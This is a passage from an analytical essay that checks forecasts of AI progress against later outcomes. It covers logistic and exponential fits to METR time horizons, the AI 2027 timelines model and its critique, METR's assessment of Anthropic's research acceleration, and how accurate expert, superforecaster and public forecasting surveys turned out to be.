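horizon = γ₁ · b(date) · (1 + γ₂ · r(date))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning. Each follows a logistic curve between 0 and 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their importance. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. On this account, base models had begun to level off when reasoning arrived, reasoning then kept the total growing, and progress would soon plateau unless another breakthrough followed.

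They also tried exponentials for b and r. That version had a typical error of 54 minutes, which they took as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible within their model. The comparison is weak evidence about the curve's shape. If γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so it could have fitted at least as well as METR's did. Its much larger error must come from their fitting method, which maximised the likelihood of the task results instead of minimising errors in minutes.

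A mathematical result in the paper supports the general idea that a run of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. In this result, a product of k logistics with evenly spaced inflection points grows like e^(kx) at first and levels off after the last inflection point. In between, the growth rate falls by roughly one unit each time another logistic levels off. Growth on a log scale can only slow down in this simplified case, but in METR's data it sped up. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning switches on partway through.

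All of these curves were judged on the data used to fit them, but models released since then allow a test on new data. For the single logistic, the ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection point. The best measured horizons around June 2025 were 91 minutes for o3 in April and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the ceiling was roughly 3 to 4.6 hours.

METR had published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That result was weak evidence by itself because the lower end of its interval was under two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite, where GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would still put it at only about seven hours.

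The second forecast took longer to test because it stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. At its inflection point in June, r was at half its maximum and b was past half, so the predicted horizon could grow less than fourfold after that. METR's seven-month trend gives a horizon of about five hours at that point, which puts the ceiling below about 20 hours. Faisal reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take people about a 40-hour work week. Those human times are mostly estimates, but they would have to be about double the true times to bring the result under the ceiling.

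Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough has happened. They allowed for one on the scale of reasoning, but gave no way to recognise it apart from continued growth. That exception makes the forecast very hard to refute and not much use for planning. Their aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they state the same aim and call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

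A fair test would cross-validate a logistic curve in the same way as Epoch AI's eight curves, with the error measure fixed beforehand. A poor score would still be evidence only against a ceiling close to current horizons, because a logistic with a distant ceiling makes almost the same short-range predictions as an exponential.

| Forecast | Rate assumed | Rate realised | Outcome and stated interval |
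|---|---|---|---|
| Line through ECI records to June 2024 (backtest) | 2.3 points a year, or 8 with older data | 18 to August 2025 | 11 to 19 points too low; no interval |
| Line through reasoning models to March 2026 (backtest) | 13 points a year | 15 to June 2026; about 22 to November, partly on the revised scale | 1 point too low in June, about 7 in November; no interval |
| Ge and colleagues, single logistic | slowing after June 2025, ceiling of 3 to 4.6 hours | doubling about every 3.6 months | too low by a factor of at least eight by November 2026; no interval |
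| Ge and colleagues, base model and reasoning | close to METR's trend until July 2026, ceiling below about 20 hours | doubling about every 3.6 months | too low by a factor of at least two by November 2026; no interval |

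## The AI 2027 scenario and its timelines model

While Ge and colleagues expected growth in the time horizon to flatten, the AI Futures Project put almost as much weight on accelerating growth as on a plain exponential. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a company's AI takes over its coding early in 2027 and develops into a superintelligence by the end of that year. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were later. The medians are later because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

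### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) modelled when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that a company's best engineer does. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and draws the uncertain quantities from distributions thousands of times:

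| Quantity | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019 and the faster growth since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. One argument for faster doublings was that people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. In all three cases, the model also adds a growing speed-up from AI that helps with AI research.

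The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems. It then adds the time AI would need to master what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and projects with vague goals. Lifland's median was 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second, while Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Allowing for factors outside the models moved Lifland's median to 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050, and Jurkovic's to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2040.

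### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, went through the model's code and published a long critique. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 10D, however large n is. If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. The table shows the effect for the median doubling time, without the speed-up from AI research or the other adjustments.

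| Horizon in March 2025 | Horizon needed | Exponential | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | September 2044 | December 2028 |

Lifland's much longer requirement delays the milestone by 28 months compared with Jurkovic's on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. When someone changed the starting horizon in the actual code to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure therefore matters more than almost any other number in the model, yet Lifland and Jurkovic treated it as exact and offered little evidence for it.

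The past data couldn't supply that evidence. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. The model's own superexponential curve fitted the data worse than either, partly because of the research speed-up. The formula for that speed-up, when applied to earlier years, implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

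Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation code never used the fit. It used date ranges that the forecasters entered themselves.

A graph published with the scenario had a similar problem, because no run of the model had produced its curve. The graph showed a smooth superexponential curve through METR's data, with each doubling 15% faster than the last, while the model used 10%. The authors had drawn a simplified curve and used 15% to roughly account for AI-assisted research. They later shared versions of the graph with new AI models added, as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them.

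The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also thought a flawed but explicit model was more useful than none, because others could criticise and improve it. Lifland accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but did not think anyone could forecast such a milestone from simple extrapolation alone. In defence of the curve's shape, the forecasters argued that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. titotal replied that with the model's median values, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, too little time for a developer to train a new model.

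The argument about infinity may be right about the long run, but it leaves open when the acceleration starts and how strong it is. The horizons measured since then don't clearly show any acceleration. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon at 50% success, 21 months of growth gives 25 hours on the model's exponential curve and 63 hours on its superexponential one. The November 2026 figure of about 40 hours is between them. The best horizon doubled about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 and about every four months over the following year, so the doubling time hardly changed. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the second doubling time would have been about a quarter shorter than the first. METR changed its tasks between these measurements, so this is only weak evidence against the superexponential curve. The model's starting doubling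 time of 4.5 months was a good estimate.

### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Progress fell furthest short of the forecast on software benchmarks. By mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% by only about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, which the leading company in the scenario had reached in June.

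The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that titotal had criticised. The authors prefer the first comparison because the graph was a mistake. But readers saw the graph in April 2025, when nobody had yet picked out the model run as a forecast.

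The higher grade probably won't last. The same model run reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. If the 40 hours from November is a 50% horizon, METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons gives an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. That is about five doublings from 15 minutes in early 2025, compared with nine in the model run.

The overall pace also depends on the weight given to computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have to average 0.53 for all 15 to average 0.75. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four also averaged 0.53, the overall figure would fall to 0.63. The table shows the aggregates that the AI Futures Project calculated, and when the coding milestone that the scenario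 places in March 2027 would arrive if progress since April 2025 kept to each pace.

| Method | Pace | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 0.58 | July 2028 |
| By category, preferred | 0.65 | March 2028 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | October 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | July 2027 |

These dates span a full year, though every row uses the same data. The group had a sensible reason to limit the weight of computing power, but it chose the weights after seeing the results. Weights published with the scenario would have been more convincing.

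The group's estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. These figures are averages since April 2025, so recent progress must have been faster than the average. If the pace was 65% over the first nine months and 80% over the first 16, it was about 100% over the last seven, assuming the group graded the same way each time.

### A slower model, then faster evidence

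The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the April 2025 model in December, before the first grading. The new model estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, and uses this to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would value above its human programmers. It then simulates the growth of computing power and research staff, both of which may slow down.

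Automating coding speeds up research only to a point, because researchers still need computing power for experiments. The model therefore also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. When an AI's research taste matches the best human researcher's, the AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher and can replace the company's whole research staff.

With median settings, the new model gave 2032 for full coding automation, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the old one. Most of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The authors said this remodelling had changed their views more than any new data had. Kokotajlo felt full coding automation was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and moved his date later.

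Their forecasts shifted back to earlier dates within months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, the value he had used a year before. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August they added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, which gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method.

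| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026, for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone also differs between rows. The first row is for a superhuman coder, which has to be faster and cheaper than an automated coder. The last row uses a harder milestone than the others, so the final revision is larger than the change in dates. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

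### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main reason for the November revision was a report on one company, Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company had invited METR to examine its internal data. METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews.

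METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes METR's chart as showing that scores on this index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio between the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

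That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the gap may arise because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also depends on internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate.

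METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to a note on redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. According to the note, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

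To double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to multiply researchers' effective labour by far more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute and better software normally contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so effective labour must be four to nine times as large. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises her rough estimate for today to about ten times, compared with the twelve or so that Anthropic's staff informally report.

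### How surprised the forecasters were

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Taking 80% of a 90% acceleration gives a similar figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They estimated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive of their forecasts, had put the chance of at least 1.7 in November at less than 4%.

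A calibrated forecaster should see a result that extreme less than once in 25 tries, so this looks like a serious failure of the model, though how serious depends on METR's uncertain estimate. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of the range METR considered plausible, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. At the top of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up would be 2.6.

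titotal was right that the old speed-up formula implied a past that had not happened. But if METR is right, the December 2025 remodelling made the forecast worse, because the new formula underestimated how much AI would speed up research by late 2026. A formula can fit the past badly and still predict the next two years better than its replacement, which is one reason to judge a model on more than one outcome.

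For their new forecast, the authors kept only the simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is less reliable because it depends entirely on runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability. The authors looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion, so those runs may have reached that speed-up for the wrong reasons.

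### Whether the revisions were predictable

A series of revisions can test a forecaster before the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of automated coding by the end of 2028 and expects news next month that is equally likely to raise that probability to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average of the two is still 40%. If the forecaster expected the average to be 50%, they should already say 50%. A calibrated forecaster therefore expects their probability to stay the same on average. Someone who keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

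Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later once, then earlier three times in a row. In the subtitle of their April 2026 update, they pointed out that they had promised to update in both directions. Four revisions are too few to show much, because if the direction of each were a coin toss, at least three of the four would go the same way 62% of the time. Counting both forecasters doesn't double the evidence, because they share models and data.

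Medians are also poorly suited to this test. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough is 20% in every year until it happens. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's median is then always about three years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without a breakthrough. The rule holds exactly only for the probability of a fixed event, such as an automated coder by the middle of 2027.

By that measure, Lifland changed his mind less in early 2026 than his medians suggest. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027. In August 2026 his 10th percentile was still around then, at June 2027, although his median had moved earlier by more than two years. He had mainly lowered the probability he gave to very late dates. The November revision was different, because a forecast that AI will probably replace human researchers in 2027 implies a much higher chance of automated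 coding by the middle of that year.

The size of the revisions is another test of calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, the squares of all their later revisions, added up until the outcome is known, should average p(1 − p). For an event at 10%, that is 0.09, which a single jump from 10% to 40% would reach. This is an average and not a limit, so large jumps are sometimes justified. But if the November jump was about that large and the forecast moves sharply back in 2027, the jump will start to look like an overreaction to one redacted report.

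| Forecast | Rate assumed | Rate realised | Outcome and stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), time horizon | doubling every 4.5 months at first | 3.6 to 3.9 months | inside the 80% interval (2.5 to 9 months); coding milestone still open |
| AI 2027 scenario, all measures | pace of 1 | 0.65 for 2025; 0.7 to 0.9 by August 2026 | slower than forecast; no interval for the overall pace |
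| Lifland and colleagues (August 2026), AI-driven speed-up in November | under 4% chance of 1.7 or more | about 1.7, inferred from METR | outside a central 90% interval, unless the true figure is near METR's low end |

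## Human forecasters compared with trend lines

A growth model is worth using only if it forecasts better than the usual alternative, which is asking people. Simple models were more accurate than experts at forecasting energy costs. Thousands of people have given numerical forecasts about AI since 2021, including AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

### Two early contests

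In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The best score on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems, was 6.9% at the time. The crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%, in the far tail of the forecast. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, the crowd expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. The crowd's 90% intervals missed both of these results but contained those on the other two benchmarks, which covered images and video.

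Flaws in the contest may explain part of this. Prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record on AI. Samotsvety worked without that limit and still gave only about a 25% chance that models would pass 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

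A trend line could not have helped in 2021, because MATH was new and had almost no earlier scores. A year later, a trend line would have been misleading. The scores on record were then 6.9% and 50.3%, about eleven months apart, and extending that gain in log odds gives about 95% for June 2023, when the actual score was 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that this score was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, so his median was only slightly too high. He had looked at overall trends but had also estimated separately how much larger models, more training data and better step-by-step reasoning could each add. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

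The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
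| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters erred partly because they started from outdated results. In the first round, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Google's Minerva model had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed that result.

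The institute also compared forecasters with simple rules on 38 questions, which covered climate and weapons as well as AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Metaculus found that its crowd robustly outperformed naive baselines on AI questions, though a naive baseline may be easier to beat than a trend line.

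### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they expected faster progress than most of the public did. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

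| Question | Value given at first | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld, computer-use tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
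| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI first put the OSWorld outcome at 66.3%, and the interval figure may refer to that.)

The almost perfect FrontierMath median came partly from two errors that cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among people who answered afterwards. The organisers also took several weeks to update the SWE-bench Verified baseline to o3's 71.7%, so some people started from an outdated number, but their combined forecast was still too high.

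Epoch AI found that many respondents had not extended the existing trend on Cybench. Some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise fast on the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast scores close to saturation.

Overall, about 77% of the respondents' 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the target of 80%. But the intervals covered only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of calibration than 906 independent intervals would be. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals.

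The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving 50% each time. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast on the third question mainly to respondents' doubts that models could give much help to people with only basic training in biology.

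People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than people who expected them later. Similarly, participants' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Knowing who forecast benchmarks well for a year is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

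The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025, about half of the actual figure. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating from two- to threefold annual growth. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the combined total was about $6.4 billion, and it grew 4.8-fold over the next year.

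The old baseline's effect on the forecast error depends on how respondents used it. A forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the baseline of $4.7 billion. If respondents took the baseline for a December figure and multiplied it by 3.4, the correct December figure would have led them to forecast about $22 billion, which would have removed half of the error on a log scale. If they knew the baseline was from August and allowed for 16 months of growth, their forecast implies that revenue would grow 2.5-fold a year. A newer baseline would then not have changed the forecast, because revenue grew at that rate between August and December.

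A trend line through the August and December figures also gives $16 billion. The human forecast and the trend line were both too low by the same amount because the annual growth factor nearly doubled.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same error. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she recorded a revenue forecast of about $17 billion and benchmark forecasts that were mostly a little too high. She had misread the revenue question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was close to $17 billion. But she thinks she got her number by multiplying the baseline, so the misreading probably made no difference.

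For December 2026, her median forecast was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described the median as about a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A trend line that repeats the 4.8-fold growth of 2025 gives $146 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. The trend line will be closer than her median unless growth nearly stopped after July and left the December total below about $128 billion.

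Other forecasters were further off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year at the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level at least five months early. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

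### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly surveys of LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three rounds.

The median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. By Todd's account, the best score was 94% in September 2026, more than three years before the forecast date.

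Those expectations implied a sharp slowdown. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored 18.7% on FrontierMath, compared with 2% for the best models five months before its release in April 2025. That is a gain of 2.4 in log odds, and going from 18.7% to 75% takes a gain of 2.6. So the median expert in effect expected models to take more than five years to make a gain similar to the one they had just made in five months. A straight line through the two scores in log odds would have been too high for 2025, forecasting about 92% when the actual score was 40.7%. But it reaches 94% in January 2026, only eight months before models did.

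The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that opened on 20 April, when the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
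| Year of the first eight-hour 80% horizon | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This nearly reached the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, which was still almost eight months away.

At METR's original doubling time, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to 3.6 hours by the end of December, so experts and superforecasters were in effect extending the old trend. At METR's newer estimate for growth since 2023, a doubling every 123 days, it would reach 6.3 hours. METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, which is closer to the newer trend and to Todd's forecast of 6 hours (with a range of about 5 to 9). Models may already have reached an eight-hour horizon, years before any group's median forecast.

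Todd's other forecasts for the panel were often too low, even when they were more bullish than most. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, for the end of 2026. That was well above the averages of all three groups, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Most panellists expected 4% of work tasks to be done with AI at the end of 2025. The outcome was 5.7%, which was within Todd's interval.

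Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so we don't yet know how often the experts' intervals will contain the outcome. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' individual probability distributions and found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. A typical expert's interval therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty across the panel.

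Some of LEAP's questions are also hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question asked how the panel itself would judge the situation in that year. An expert could believe that rapid progress is likely and still doubt that most panellists will say so. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its wording, and titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, published an explanation of the error.

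### Questions with no trend to extend

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054. The seven Millennium Prize problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and people had solved only one since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

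If the chance were the same every year, the researchers' median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public a similar question in August and September 2025, but it also counted substantial help from AI. The median expert was more optimistic about the long run, giving 60% by 2040, or about 6% for the first year if the chance is constant. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by December 2027.

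No growth model could have directly predicted the date of this event, because AI had never solved such a problem. A forecaster could have extended the trend in scores on mathematics benchmarks, but would still have needed to guess which score corresponds to solving a famous open problem. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in July 2025. But one correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, because so many people make public predictions.

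Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include ten tasks that also had no trend to extend. She gave each of five easier tasks about an 80% chance of falling to AI by the end of the year, and each of five harder ones about 20%. In August she graded them on Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models:

| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match top players at *Slay the Spire 2* | not done |
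| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | on track | Make a festival-quality short film | possible by December |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 | done | Write a paper for a top journal | done in spirit |

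Cotra concluded that AI was completing tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities may still turn out well calibrated, because they cover only whether each task is done by the deadline. If AI has done four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, she will have been exactly right. The grade for the journal paper is the least certain. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people replying to her on X doubted that AI agents could explain their research well enough to write the paper alone.

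She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks also made them easier for AI. She saw AI agents' weak judgment and reliability as serious obstacles to planning a wedding, which involves weeks of negotiation with suppliers.

### People and lines on the same questions

The next table compares human forecasts with a trend line on each of eight questions. For the three coding and security benchmarks, the trend lines are live forecasts for January 2026 that Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025. The other trend lines are simple calculations from data available when people made their forecasts, except that the revenue line uses a December 2024 total that the survey's respondents did not have.

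| Question | People | Trend line | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | slightly above the outcome (Steinhardt) | 95% | 69.6% | people |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | people |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | about equal |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 66% | 82% | line |
| AI revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | equal |
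| Public concern, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.45%, if unchanged | about 0.6% | line |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 80% (Cotra) | 85% | 94% by September | line |
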